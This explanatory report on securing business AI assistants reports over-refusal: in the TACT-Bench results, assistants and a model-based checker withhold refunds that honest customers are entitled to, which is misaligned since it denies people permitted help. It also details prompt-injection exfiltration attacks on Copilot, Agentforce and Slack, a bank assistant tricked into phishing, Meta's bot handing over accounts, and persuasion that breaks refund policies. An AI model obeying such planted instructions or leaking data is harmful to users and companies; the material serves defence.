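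For an internal store, permissions matter more than any of the defences above. If the search checks each employee's rights before it returns a chunk, N covers only the documents that employee may already open. Marlow's warehouse worker could then copy the staff handbook through the assistant, but not the pay data, however many questions she asked. The check has to cover the search index as well as the original files. Tran and colleagues cite a demonstration in which Microsoft's workplace assistant revealed content from a supposedly deleted confidential document.

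## Taking internal documents through an employee's assistant

Permission checks stop Marlow's warehouse worker from reading board papers through the employee assistant, but they let a director read them. An outsider who wants the papers could therefore message the director to try to influence her assistant, which reads messages from strangers and can search everything she can open.

### Why outsiders target an assistant they can't open

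Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Microsoft's office software. When an employee asks it a question, it searches her mailbox, stored files, internal web pages and chat history. Only her organization's staff can use Copilot, but anyone can send email to the mailbox it searches. In *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, Ravia (2025) argues that this exposes Copilot to outsiders even though they can't open it.

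The search may apply every permission correctly and still be open to attack. The request comes from the employee's own account, and she has a right to each file the search returns. The risk arises when the assistant's context contains both those files and an email planted by a stranger.

The stranger also needs to receive the result. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", gives the three conditions for this kind of theft in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025): access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker controls, and a way to send information out. Marlow's employee assistant meets all three, since it can read internal documents, reads email from outside, and can send email.

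Removing any one of the three would prevent the theft, but the first two are the main reason for having the assistant. When a buyer at Marlow asks it to compare a supplier's latest email with the contract, it has to read outside text and private data together. Companies that make assistants have therefore concentrated on stopping data from getting out. Willison lists 14 products, from ChatGPT to Amazon Q, in which he saw this type of attack between April 2023 and February 2025. He says the makers fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by closing the route the data had taken.

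In August 2024, PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* described how a post in a public channel could make Slack's assistant leak data from a colleague's private channel. Slack, which had at first called the search behaviour intended, announced a patch a day later, according to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*.

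### EchoLeak

Unlike the Slack attack, EchoLeak, which the security firm Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, did not require the victim to click a link. Ravia, who led the research, calls it the first zero-click flaw in a major AI application to cause concrete security damage.

The attacker emails an employee, who doesn't need to open the message. When she later asks Copilot a question about her work, the search returns a passage from the email along with passages from her files. The email contains instructions to pick out the most sensitive information in the context and write it into the web address of an image. Copilot includes the image in its answer. The employee's browser automatically tries to load the image, which sends the whole address, including the stolen information, to a server the attacker can read. Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in *EchoLeak* that she would see nothing more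 suspicious than a broken image.

The attack depends on the search retrieving the planted email. A short email about one subject would rarely be retrieved, so the researchers wrote a long one that covered several common office subjects, such as starting a new job and taking leave. The software split the email into chunks, and different chunks could match different questions. The researchers didn't know how Copilot's search worked internally, but in their demonstration it retrieved the email for questions on various topics. Ravia gives no success rate, so we can't tell how long a real attacker would have had to wait.

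Microsoft had safeguards at every stage, and the attack got past each of them for a different reason.

| Stage | Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| The email enters the context | A classifier that detects prompt injection | The email read like instructions to a human colleague and never mentioned an AI |
| Copilot writes an outside address in its answer | A filter that removes outside links and images | The filter didn't recognise a less common way of writing them |
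| The browser loads the image | A list of the sites from which the page may load images | A Microsoft service on the list would fetch other addresses on request |
| The employee looks at the sources | References to the material behind the answer | The email's instructions kept Copilot from mentioning it |

The browser's list of allowed sites took the researchers longest to get around. Their first version produced a link, which the employee would have had to click. They replaced the link with an image, but the browser blocked it because the attacker's site wasn't on the list. They then found a Microsoft SharePoint service on the list that would contact the attacker's site for them, but only if the employee had accepted an invitation from a stranger. Finally, they found a similar service in Microsoft Teams that needed no invitation.

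Most of these were ordinary software faults. Engineers can update a filter to recognise another link format, and they can stop a service from fetching strangers' web addresses. The classifier is harder to fix because genuine emails often contain instructions too. A supplier might ask a Marlow buyer to collect the figures for a project and keep the request confidential, and a classifier that blocked every such email would make the assistant much less useful.

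Ravia proposes a narrower target, "LLM scope violation", in which untrusted text leads a model to use trusted data without the user's consent. An email from outside would then be suspect if it referred to information beyond the email itself, however politely it was worded. He compares this with memory errors, where naming one specific kind, the stack overflow, helped engineers develop a specific protection against it. Willison (2025) doubts that the pattern is new or needs a name, because language models have never been able to take account of where their text came from. The two views are compatible, since the cause is old but a narrower description could still help someone write a better detector.

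Anything in Copilot's context could leak, including earlier messages in the conversation, the files the search had just fetched, and the names of the user and her organization. The context holds much less than everything the employee can open. If she asked about parental leave, it would contain material about parental leave, but not the board papers unless she had discussed them earlier in the same chat. A web address also holds only a limited amount of text, so one leak could easily carry a password or a contract price, but copying a long report would take many.

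INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the Spanish national cybersecurity institute's database entry for EchoLeak, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 on the standard CVSS scale.

### What Microsoft changed after EchoLeak

Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft began partial repairs in the spring and completed the fix in May, before the public disclosure on 11 June. It made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said it had no evidence that attackers had used the flaw. As far as Ravia knows, no setting available to administrators would have prevented the attack before the fix.

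According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from outside material. They also mention reports of new options to exclude outside messages from some of Copilot's answers.

Those options address a different condition of the attack. Reddy and Gujral write that EchoLeak would fail by design if an assistant never used strangers' emails to answer questions about internal projects. This would make Marlow's assistant less useful, because a supplier's email about a late delivery belongs in the answer to a question about that delivery. As a compromise, they suggest searching internal sources by default and including outside messages only when the employee asks for them. The buyer could still ask about the supplier's email, but a planted message would no longer turn up in an answer about leave.

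Their evidence for this is theoretical, since they worked from published accounts and neither reproduced the attack nor tested a defence. Their comparison of defences marks the internal-by-default rule as failing against the automatic leak, which seems to contradict their claim that the rule would defeat EchoLeak by design. They expect restrictions on where the browser may send requests, and a human check on outside content, to stop the leak itself.

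### ForcedLeak and the expired domain

A few months later, Salesforce had a very similar problem with Agentforce, its platform that lets customers build AI agents that work with their CRM records. Noma Security reported the flaw on 28 July 2025 and named it ForcedLeak. The Hacker News (2025) reports that it had a CVSS score of 9.4 and affected organizations that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead, a feature that turns submissions on a public web form into sales leads in the CRM.

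An attack through Marlow's contact form works in much the same way. A stranger hides instructions in the description of an enquiry. The text stays in the CRM until an employee asks the agent to process new enquiries. The agent processes them, but also follows the hidden instructions, looks up other people's records and writes them into the address of an image. According to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*, the agent in Noma's demonstration collected email addresses.

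Salesforce also kept a list of sites from which its pages could load images. Salesforce had once used one of the listed domains in its operations, but the registration had expired and anyone could buy it for about $5. The researchers bought it. Salesforce's software still allowed requests to the domain, and the stolen lead data appeared in the logs of the researchers' server, as Willison describes.

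Salesforce took back the domain and corrected the list. It then added a control called Trusted URLs, which prevents agents from sending output to addresses that aren't on an approved list. The control covers links that an agent writes as well as images that a browser loads, so it closes more routes than the original list did. But it still depends on somebody at Salesforce or the customer noticing when an entry goes out of date.

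Ravia told The Hacker News that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak adapted to Salesforce, and predicted more such flaws in popular agents. The next prominent one, like EchoLeak, was in Copilot.

### SearchLeak and the helpful service

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on the search function of Copilot's enterprise version. The attacker could send an employee a link by email or chat. The link went to a genuine Microsoft address, so software that checks for suspicious sites was unlikely to block it. It also contained a search query for Copilot. When the employee clicked the link, Copilot treated the query as instructions and carried them out with the employee's permissions.

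Unlike EchoLeak, this attack didn't depend on a planted email turning up in a search, and it let the attacker choose what Copilot looked for. But it required the employee to click the link.

Microsoft had a safeguard that turned the code for dangerous images in Copilot's answers into harmless text, but it ran only after Copilot had finished the answer. The browser displayed the answer while Copilot was still writing it, so it requested the image before the safeguard ran.

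The browser's list of approved sites should then have stopped the request from reaching the attacker. But the list included Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which has a feature that examines an image at any address a user provides. The browser sent its request to Bing, and Bing's servers contacted the attacker's server to fetch the supposed image. The list restricts only the employee's browser, so it didn't block Bing's request.

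In its published demonstration, Varonis extracted the subject line of an email. Companies often put login codes in subject lines, and a fresh code could let the attacker into another account. Varonis says the attacker effectively inherits the victim's access to the organization's data. The attacker can have Copilot search everything the victim is allowed to read, but receives only what Copilot finds and puts in its answer.

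Microsoft disclosed the flaw as CVE-2026-42824 on 4 June 2026, after fixing it on its own servers. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) labels it critical but gives it a CVSS score of 6.5, partly because the attack requires a click. The US vulnerability database scored it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails*.

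| | EchoLeak | ForcedLeak | SearchLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Salesforce Agentforce | Microsoft 365 Copilot search |
| How the attacker's text arrived | An email that the search retrieved | A public web form | A link to a Microsoft address |
| What the employee did | Asked an ordinary question | Asked the agent to process an enquiry | Clicked the link |
| Approved destination | A Microsoft Teams service | A domain that had expired | Bing |
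| How the data reached the attacker | The service fetched the attacker's address | The attacker could own the domain | Bing fetched the attacker's address |
| CVSS score | 9.3 | 9.4 | 6.5 (Microsoft), 7.5 (US database) |
| Fixed by | May 2025 | September 2025 | June 2026 |

### Why lists of approved destinations fail

The browser checks only that the domain name in a request matches one on a list of approved destinations. It doesn't check who owns that domain now, which is the gap ForcedLeak exploited, or what the server will do with the request, which is the gap the two Copilot attacks exploited.

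Long lists make both problems worse. The list of image sources that Ravia published in 2025 had about 30 entries, some of which covered every site under a domain, and it already included Bing. Microsoft stopped one approved service from passing on data that year, but a year later Varonis found that another service on the list could also pass on data. Between the two disclosures, Microsoft (2025) wrote that it responds to each reported flaw by looking for others of the same general kind. SearchLeak suggests that this is hard in a company with so many services, each of which may have a good reason to fetch an address that a user supplies.

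Varonis recommends treating any approved site that fetches addresses on request as a possible route for stealing data. Marlow could do this fairly easily, because its employee assistant has little need for outside images. It could approve only the domains of its own image servers and make sure their registrations don't expire. Varonis also advises cleaning each part of an answer before the browser displays it, so that the browser never acts on the uncleaned version.

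### Closing the other ways out

Images have attracted the most attention because they load without a click, but an assistant may have other ways to send data out. Microsoft also lists clickable links, tools and covert signals. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, adds the previews that chat programs such as Slack generate when someone posts a link. The program fetches the linked page to show its title and picture, so a link in an assistant's message can leak data even if nobody clicks it.

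| Way out | What sends the data | How to close it | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image in an answer | The browser, automatically | Don't display outside images | Charts and pictures from other sites |
| Link in an answer | The employee's click | Remove links, or allow only approved sites | Direct links to outside sources |
| Link preview | The chat program, automatically | Turn off previews for the assistant's messages | Titles and pictures beside links |
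| Tool that sends or publishes | The assistant | Remove the tool, limit its recipients or require approval | Some automation |
| Covert signal | A tool whose use an outsider can notice | Hide the tool's effects from outsiders | Depends on the tool |

A covert signal can be as small as whether the assistant used a tool. An attacker who can observe this learns only one bit at a time, which is slow, but it means that closing the obvious routes doesn't guarantee that no data can leak.

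Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which only lower the odds of an attack, from deterministic ones, which are hard boundaries of the kind Bargury recommends. Its injection classifier is probabilistic, and so is Spotlighting, which marks or encodes outside text to help the model recognise it as data. Refusing to display outside images is deterministic because the browser never requests them, whatever the model has written. Microsoft says it designs its products assuming that some injections will get through, and uses deterministic blocks to prevent them from doing harm.

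Willison is sceptical of products that promise to detect 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security. Suppose an attacker sends 50 differently worded emails to Marlow's staff, and a detector has a 95% chance of catching each one. If those chances were independent, the detector would have a 0.95^50, or about 8%, chance of catching all 50. They wouldn't be, because a detector tends to catch or miss similar emails together. But an attacker who finds one wording that gets through can keep using it.

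Google uses a deterministic block on external images in its Gemini assistant. In a statement that Checkmarx quotes, Google says that its software identifies the addresses of these images and "will not render them", so EchoLeak's image technique doesn't apply to Gemini. The statement covers only images, so it doesn't rule out a leak through a link or a tool.

When an assistant can use tools, the usual protection is to ask the employee to approve its actions. Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, for example, but the employee has to approve the text and send it herself. This works well when the suspicious part is visible, such as an unfamiliar recipient, but less well when someone approves dozens of drafts a day and has stopped reading them closely.

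These protections apply to a product as its maker supplies it. Willison points out that a customer who connects extra tools can combine all three conditions again. Copilot's maker can block images in Copilot, but if Marlow connected its own assistant to a tool that posts to a public website, only Marlow could decide what that tool may publish.

### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI has gone further than blocking individual routes with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that turns off or limits most of the features that can contact the outside world. It launched the setting for enterprise plans in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the assistant can still browse the web, but only through stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The setting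 also turns off images in ordinary answers, file downloads, and the modes that let ChatGPT carry out long research tasks or operate a browser by itself.

OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* says that, with the setting on, malicious instructions can still reach the model through an uploaded file or a stored web page and make an answer wrong. The setting aims only to prevent the last stage of an attack, in which the data leaves, and OpenAI doesn't guarantee that it will succeed.

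For a company, the largest remaining risk probably comes from connected apps. In managed workspaces, Lockdown Mode doesn't disable apps automatically, because some work depends on them. The administrator chooses which apps, and which actions within them, remain available. OpenAI advises against allowing any action that writes information where an attacker might see it. It sees less risk of data leaking out through reads from a trusted app, although those reads may still give the assistant the data an attacker wants.

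Marlow could therefore give its directors' assistant access to the document store but not to the tool for sending email. The directors would lose some convenience, but an attacker who planted an email would have far fewer ways to get the board papers out.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomes Lockdown Mode because it relies on fixed rules instead of asking another AI model to judge what is safe. He considers the ability to send data out by far the easiest of the three conditions to remove without making the assistant much less useful. He also concludes that if some users need Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT's default settings don't offer robust protection against a determined attacker.

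OpenAI says the setting is meant for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organizations, and that most people don't need it. But an attacker cares more about what an employee can open than about her job title. At Marlow, a junior human resources employee can read everyone's pay data and receives email from job applicants every day, so she may need the setting as much as a director does.

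Fixed rules also have to work in every part of the application. Researchers at the security firm Check Point bypassed Lockdown Mode through a flaw that OpenAI repaired in September 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026).

### Files that employees can already open

An employee who wants internal documents for herself can read them in the assistant's answers, so blocking images and links that could send data out doesn't stop her. She may not need prompt injection either.

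Suppose a manager at Marlow saved a spreadsheet of salaries in a folder that all staff can open. Nobody noticed for years, because nobody had a reason to look through that folder. Then the company introduced the employee assistant, and the warehouse worker asked it what supervisors earn. The search found the spreadsheet, checked that she had permission to open it, and passed the relevant rows to the model. Every part of the system worked correctly, but the assistant exposed the manager's mistake by making the file easy to find.

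An employee can also do this deliberately. TechInformed reports that Microsoft's guidance on prompt abuse has a category for requests designed to extract the full contents of sensitive files. Such requests may be easier to detect than the warehouse worker's question, which an employee might ask innocently.

Microsoft lets customers attach sensitivity labels to files and use Purview, its data governance product, to stop Copilot from summarising files with particular labels. This works only if someone has labelled the file, and the salary spreadsheet would probably have no label, for the same reason that it was in the wrong folder. Marlow would do better to find widely shared files and correct their permissions before switching the assistant on. That would protect the spreadsheet from people who browse the folder as well as from people who ask the assistant.

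Switching to another assistant wouldn't fix oversharing. OpenAI says ChatGPT's apps don't override permissions in the systems they connect to, so an employee gains no new access but keeps any excessive access she already has. Oversharing also makes outside attacks more damaging. If every employee can open the salary spreadsheet, an attacker could use a planted email to reach it through any employee's assistant, without having to target someone in human resources.

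### Assistants that use a shared account

An assistant can also give employees access to files they aren't permitted to open if it searches with the broad rights of a service account, which belongs to the software rather than to a person. Developers may find this convenient because one account can serve the whole company.

Beede found this problem in production by attacking two Slack assistants, and presented the results at DEF CON 34. The assistants were connected to systems such as email, Zoom and GitHub. In group conversations, the testers got an assistant to disclose other employees' Gmail and Zoom data. They also used prompt injection to obtain part of a service account's credentials.

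In a group conversation, the assistant has to keep track of who made each request and whose data is already in the context. Even if it gets this right, everyone in the conversation can read the answer. If a human resources manager at Marlow asked about an employee's pay in a shared channel, a search with her permissions would correctly return the figure, and the assistant would then show it to the whole channel. The software needs to check the permissions of everyone who will see an answer, not just the person who asked, or send sensitive answers privately.

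Beede also found that an assistant could still reach GitHub after a user had explicitly disconnected it. An employee who disconnected the account because she suspected a problem would have believed it was safe.

Beede gives no figures for attempts or successes. The results show that assistants used for real work had these faults, but not how easily an ordinary employee could have exploited them.

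A company can fix the problem of the shared account by running each search with the permissions of the employee who asked, and letting those permissions expire when the task is finished. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* recommends such short-lived privileges, on the assumption that some attacks will succeed.

Beede's testers also tricked an assistant into posting a formatted phishing message to a Slack channel that all staff could read. The message came from the company's own assistant, so employees had more reason to trust it than an email from a stranger.

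## Making the assistant break its rules on refunds, accounts and messages

Some attackers want an assistant to act rather than reveal data. They may be after money, control of an account or a message sent in the company's name. Beede's testers made an assistant post a phishing message in Slack and took no data. A customer who asks Marlow's support assistant for a $500 refund that the rules don't allow also wants it to act.

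### Rules in the prompt and rules in the tool

If Marlow's $100 refund limit exists only in the system prompt, the refund tool will pay any amount the model submits. A customer who wants $500 only has to persuade the model, and can start a new chat after each refusal.

Marlow could write the limit into the refund tool instead. The model could still request $500, but the tool would reject any amount over the limit and pass the case to an employee. A persuasive customer might get the assistant to promise the money, leaving Marlow with a complaint to handle, but no payment would go out.

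In the best-known early case, from December 2023, a visitor to the website of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, used direct prompt injection to make its chatbot accept an offer of $1 for a new Chevrolet Tahoe and call the deal legally binding. The dealer took the chatbot down and didn't sell the car. That chatbot only made a promise, but many assistants now have tools, so a concession can take effect before any employee sees it.

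### The Instagram account takeovers

In March 2026 Meta announced it was extending its AI support assistant to all Facebook and Instagram accounts. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reports that the assistant could reset passwords and do other account maintenance. Meta designed the recovery tool for people who had lost access to their accounts, a problem that could otherwise take weeks to resolve.

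Attackers used Meta's AI assistant to take over other people's Instagram accounts. In a video that circulated on Telegram, someone asked the assistant to link a target's account to a new email address. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the assistant then sent that address a one-time code that allowed a password reset. The Next Web's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by asking Meta's own AI chatbot* reports that TechCrunch partly confirmed the story by verifying that the mailbox in the video had received the code.

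The stolen accounts included the Obama White House account, unused since 2017, and those of the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member and the cosmetics chain Sephora. Attackers defaced the White House and Space Force accounts with pro-Iranian images. They also took several short usernames, which they said could be resold for more than half a million dollars.

Attackers had been using the method for about six weeks when it became widely known on 31 May. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, and lists 20,225 people affected. Meta says it disabled the tool and cancelled the outstanding reset links on the day it discovered the attacks. Takeovers reportedly continued after the company announced a fix (The Next Web, *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*).

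this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* gives the total as "at least" 20,225, but it is probably closer to a maximum. In Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, the company calls its count of 37 users in that state an upper bound, because some of the accounts may have been opened by their real owners. Meta makes this remark only about Nebraska, though the same reasoning should apply to the national figure.

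The Nebraska count covers users without two-factor authentication whose passwords the tool had reset and whose accounts an outsider had probably entered. Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* reports that attackers could also request resets for accounts with this protection. If Meta counted the same way nationally, the tool could have reset more than 20,225 passwords.

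Meta's letter and the attackers' statements both indicate that a new password wasn't enough to enter an account protected by a second factor. According to Krebs on Security, even codes sent by text message, the weakest form Instagram offers, would probably have stopped the attack. The second factor helped because the login software required it regardless of what had happened in the support chat. It would have helped much less if the assistant had been able to turn it off.

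An attacker who got in could potentially see the owner's email address, phone number, date of birth, posts, private messages, activity, and any linked accounts and services. Meta said it didn't know what personal information, if any, the attackers had accessed.

### A tricked chatbot or a missing check

Press reports described a chatbot that hackers had tricked into giving away accounts. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the network company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as easy to persuade as human support staff.

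Meta gives a different explanation in its letter, saying that the tool "functioned as intended" and that the fault was in "a separate code path". That code should have compared the email address in the request with the one on the account and rejected any mismatch. Instead, the system sent a password reset link to whatever address the attacker gave.

In both versions, an outsider asked for access and the system sent it to an address the owner had never used. The versions differ on which part of the system should have prevented this. The reported request contained very little trickery, and Willison (2026) thought it hardly qualified as prompt injection. If Meta is right, even a model that followed its instructions perfectly would have produced the same result, because Meta relied on other software to check the address. The model would have been in much the same position as the email agents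 that received a false identity from the systems around them.

Meta has an interest in this explanation, since a bug in one check sounds easier to fix than an assistant that can be tricked, and outsiders can't inspect the code. But the company gave the explanation to a state attorney general, and its planned repair is consistent with it. Meta said it would fix the email check before relaunching the tool and was reviewing similar recovery processes on its other platforms.

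Even according to Meta, only one check protected accounts from being taken over through a chat. Willison advises against giving a support bot the power to hand over an account in one step. This is hard to apply to account recovery, because some genuine users can no longer use the email address on file to confirm a change. For them, a company could notify the old address and wait a few days before making the change, to give the real owner time to object.

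### Persuading an airline's agent

The Instagram attackers barely had to argue, but a better argument can make a large difference when a rule exists only in the prompt. Nakash, Kour and colleagues at IBM found this in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (2025). They built their test, tau-break, from tau-bench, the customer-service test that Zhao and colleagues later used to study customers who share a name.

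Tau-bench includes 50 tasks for an airline's agent, most of them legitimate. To find the others, the researchers ran an agent that ignored the airline's policy, compared its actions with those the policy allowed, and inspected the differences by hand. They kept 20 tasks in which the customer wanted something forbidden, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket. They produced 30 more tasks for an online shop by adding a rule that the agent must authenticate customers before sensitive actions.

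An attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the forbidden action. When GPT-4o played both the agent and the customer, using no particular strategy succeeded in 42.5% of the airline conversations. CRAFT, an attack system that read the airline's policy and planned a story around it, succeeded in 70.0%. A well-known general jailbreak succeeded in 35.0%, less often than using no particular strategy. These figures come from four runs of each task, or 80 conversations per method.

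The researchers found three kinds of persuasion in the conversations: presenting a false or hypothetical situation as fact, leaving out details that would disqualify the request, and pressing on after a refusal. In one example, a customer who can't cancel a ticket under the rules falsely claims to have bought insurance. The agent can't tell from the customer's manner whether the claim is true, but the booking record would show it. If the cancellation tool checked that record itself, it would reject the request.

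Knowing the policy helped the attacker. When the researchers removed the part of CRAFT that picked out the relevant rules, its success rate fell from 70.0% to 55.0%. The drop suggests roughly how much a leaked system prompt could help a dishonest customer, although many companies publish their refund rules anyway.

The shop's authentication rule was harder to break. CRAFT got past it in 2.5% of single attempts against GPT-4o and 31.7% against Qwen2.5 70B, the weakest of the five models. The shop's agent had a tool for authenticating customers, whereas the airline's rules combine ticket types, dates and insurance, which may explain much of the difference. With four attempts, the chance of at least one success rose to 6.7% against GPT-4o and 46.7% against Qwen.

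Nakash and colleagues also tried to strengthen the agents by changing their prompts. Telling an agent that the policy outranked the user helped little. Repeating the relevant rules before every reply worked best. Even then, across the five models, CRAFT succeeded in at least one of four attempts on more than 80% of the airline tasks.

### Honest and dishonest customers

CRAFT could read the full policy, which a stranger may not be able to do, and its targets were models from 2024. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models against customers who couldn't see the rules. It used a simulated shop with a written policy and 33 tools, and 17 situations in which a dishonest customer wants something the policy explicitly forbids.

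Each situation also has at least one honest customer who wants something similar that the policy allows. In one pair, both customers are returning a gift. The honest one wants the refund on a gift card already on the account, and the dishonest one wants the value sent to a new email address. An assistant that refused both requests would stop the dishonest customer but also deny the honest one a refund the policy allows.

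The researchers turned the 17 situations into 153 dishonest conversations and 207 honest ones by changing names, orders and other details. GPT-5.6 Sol played the customers. Dishonest customers changed tactics when the assistant refused, for instance by claiming urgency or an earlier approval, saying the shop's records were out of date, or asking for a manager. If every tactic failed, they asked for whatever the policy allowed, if anything.

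An assistant failed if it used a forbidden tool or left the shop's records in the wrong state. Under the second condition, an assistant also failed if it resisted the attack but then refused the permitted help, so the failure rate is higher than the rate of successful attacks. The table shows the failure rate for the dishonest conversations, rounded to whole percentages.

| Assistant | Customer without set tactics | Customer who adapts tactics | Attack after an honest request | Adaptive customer, with code checks | Adaptive customer, with a model checking |
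|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 29% | 47% | 64% | 35% | 33% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 23% | 48% | 64% | 37% | 35% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17% | 42% | 66% | 31% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12% | 28% | 42% | 27% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22% | 36% | 51% | 29% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 34% | 51% | 27% | 26% |
| Average | 20% | 39% | 56% | 31% | 30% |

The third column of results comes from 353 separate tasks, in which the customer first completed an unrelated, honest request in the same conversation. Every assistant failed more often after the honest request. Longer conversations don't seem to explain this, because two of the models failed in 39.9% of attacks of similar length without the honest request, compared with 57.2% with it. Reminding two models of the full policy just before the attack made almost no difference. Hashemi Rad and colleagues attribute the effect to trust. It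 suggests that a customer's good behaviour earlier in a chat is poor evidence about their next request.

The results depended heavily on the type of rule. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash failed every time a customer tried to change a recovery email and reset the password, or sought a refund without returning the item. They never failed when a customer wanted to return something after the deadline, while the three open-weight models almost always failed that test. All six handled final-sale items correctly. The order record shows the purchase date and whether the item was a final sale, so a capable model can check the request against it.

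The shop's password reset tool relied on the model to use only a verified address from the account. The tool's description included this rule, but its code checked only that the account existed, then reported sending a link to any address the model supplied. The researchers built it this way to reflect real tools that depend on the agent to check authorisation. According to Meta, Instagram's code was supposed to do that check but failed, which could also send a reset link to a stranger.

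### Checks by code and by another model

TACT-Bench also compared two ways of checking an action before it takes effect. Tool-Guard uses ordinary code to compare each proposed action with the shop's policy and records. Policy-Guard gives the policy and the conversation to a second language model, which approves or blocks the action. On average, Tool-Guard lowered the failure rate by 8 points and Policy-Guard by 9.

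The two differed in honest conversations, where Tool-Guard blocked no more than 5.9% of the proposed changes with any assistant, while Policy-Guard blocked between 18.4% and 38.3%. Some of those blocks were correct, because assistants make mistakes with honest customers too. But in 8.1% of honest conversations, Policy-Guard never approved an action that the customer was entitled to.

Tool-Guard also stopped every forbidden action in conversations with honest customers. Without it, the three open-weight models took forbidden actions in 4% to 7% of these conversations, for example by issuing store credit when the customer had asked for a valid refund. A check in code can therefore be useful even when every customer is honest.

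Some of the 31% failure rate that remains with code checks probably comes from the assistant withholding permitted help, which blocking an action can't fix. Tool-Guard also misses violations that are evident only from the conversation. For instance, if the policy requires the customer's explicit consent but the software doesn't record it, the code has nothing to check. Claude Opus 4.8's failure rate fell only from 28% to 27%, which suggests that few of its failures were violations visible in the shop's records.

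### A phishing message from the bank's own assistant

A bank's assistant can still mislead customers even if checks like these protect every payment. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a flaw that their security firm, Blue41, found while testing the assistant of Bunq, a European digital bank with more than 20 million customers.

The attacker sent the customer €0.02 and put instructions in the transfer description. When the customer later asked the assistant about recent transactions, it retrieved the description along with the rest of the payment data. In the demonstration, the assistant then showed the customer a phishing message that looked like a request from the bank to verify their identity again.

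This was indirect prompt injection, and the attacker didn't need the customer's password or access to their phone. Like the phishing message in Slack, this message came from an assistant the reader had reason to trust, and it could also mention the customer's real transactions. The assistant didn't need permission to move money, because the attacker wanted to exploit the customer's trust in it.

Bunq already had filters for prompt injection, but they missed the text because it resembled ordinary transaction data and didn't contain the usual signs of an attack. Microsoft's classifier missed the EchoLeak email for much the same reason.

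Permissions wouldn't have helped either, because customers are allowed to see their own transactions. Blue41 and Bunq instead discussed giving the assistant fewer transaction fields, separating data from instructions, restricting links to outside sites, and monitoring for unusual answers. Vissers and Van hamme say they and the bank confirmed that the fixes worked. Their account describes a controlled demonstration and gives no success rate, so it shows the attack was possible but not how reliably it worked.

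A check in code would be a good way to restrict links. If the app removed every link except those to the bank's own pages, a false message could still appear, but it couldn't send the customer to a fake login page with one tap. An attacker could still use the message to ask for a phone call or for a password in the chat, so it would also help to keep strangers' text out of the context when a question doesn't require it. For example, an assistant can total last month's spending without reading any payment descriptions.

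### Which rules need a check in code

Marlow could sort its rules by whether the software has the facts to apply them and by how much harm a wrong decision would do.

| Marlow's rule | What decides it | Who should apply it |
|---|---|---|
| No refund above $100 without approval | The amount and a recorded approval | Refund tool |
| Refunds go to the original payment method | The payment record | Refund tool |
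| No returns after the deadline | The delivery date | Refund tool |
| Only the owner may change account details | The login and a confirmation from the owner | Account software |
| Confirmation emails go only to the customer | The address on the account | Email tool |
| Damaged items qualify for a replacement | The customer's description and photographs | Model, within a spending limit; staff above it |
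| Answers are polite and stay on the subject | The conversation | Model |

Code should apply the first five rules, because each depends on facts in Marlow's records and a mistake could lead to the loss of money or an account. The model can still explain these rules and collect the information a tool needs. If the model gets the deadline wrong, the refund tool will catch the error.

Damage claims are harder because somebody has to judge whether a photograph shows a cracked lamp or only a shadow, which a fixed rule would do badly. The model can reasonably make that judgement for a $20 lampshade, as long as the tool limits how much the model can give away. The limit has to cover the customer's total claims over a period as well as each claim, or a dishonest customer could make ten claims of $99. An employee should decide a claim for a $2,000 sofa.

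Marlow can leave tone and subject to the model, since a rude or irrelevant answer is usually easy to correct. Promises about price need more care, as the Chevrolet dealer found. Marlow could have the website display prices and refund amounts directly from its records, so customers don't have to rely on the model's wording.

A check in code is only as reliable as the facts it uses. If the refund tool relied on the model to report whether a manager had approved a payment, a customer could try to get the model to report an approval that no manager gave. The approval has to come from the manager's own account, just as the customer's identity has to come from the login. Marlow should also test each check by sending requests straight to the tool, including one with an email address that doesn't match the account. Such a test could have revealed the Instagram flaw without any conversation with the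 chatbot.

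## Reaching the same data through flaws in the surrounding software

An attacker can also bypass the assistant and send requests directly to Marlow's software. They can take system prompts, customer records and documents by exploiting a flaw in the database or using a stolen access token.

### McKinsey's Lilli

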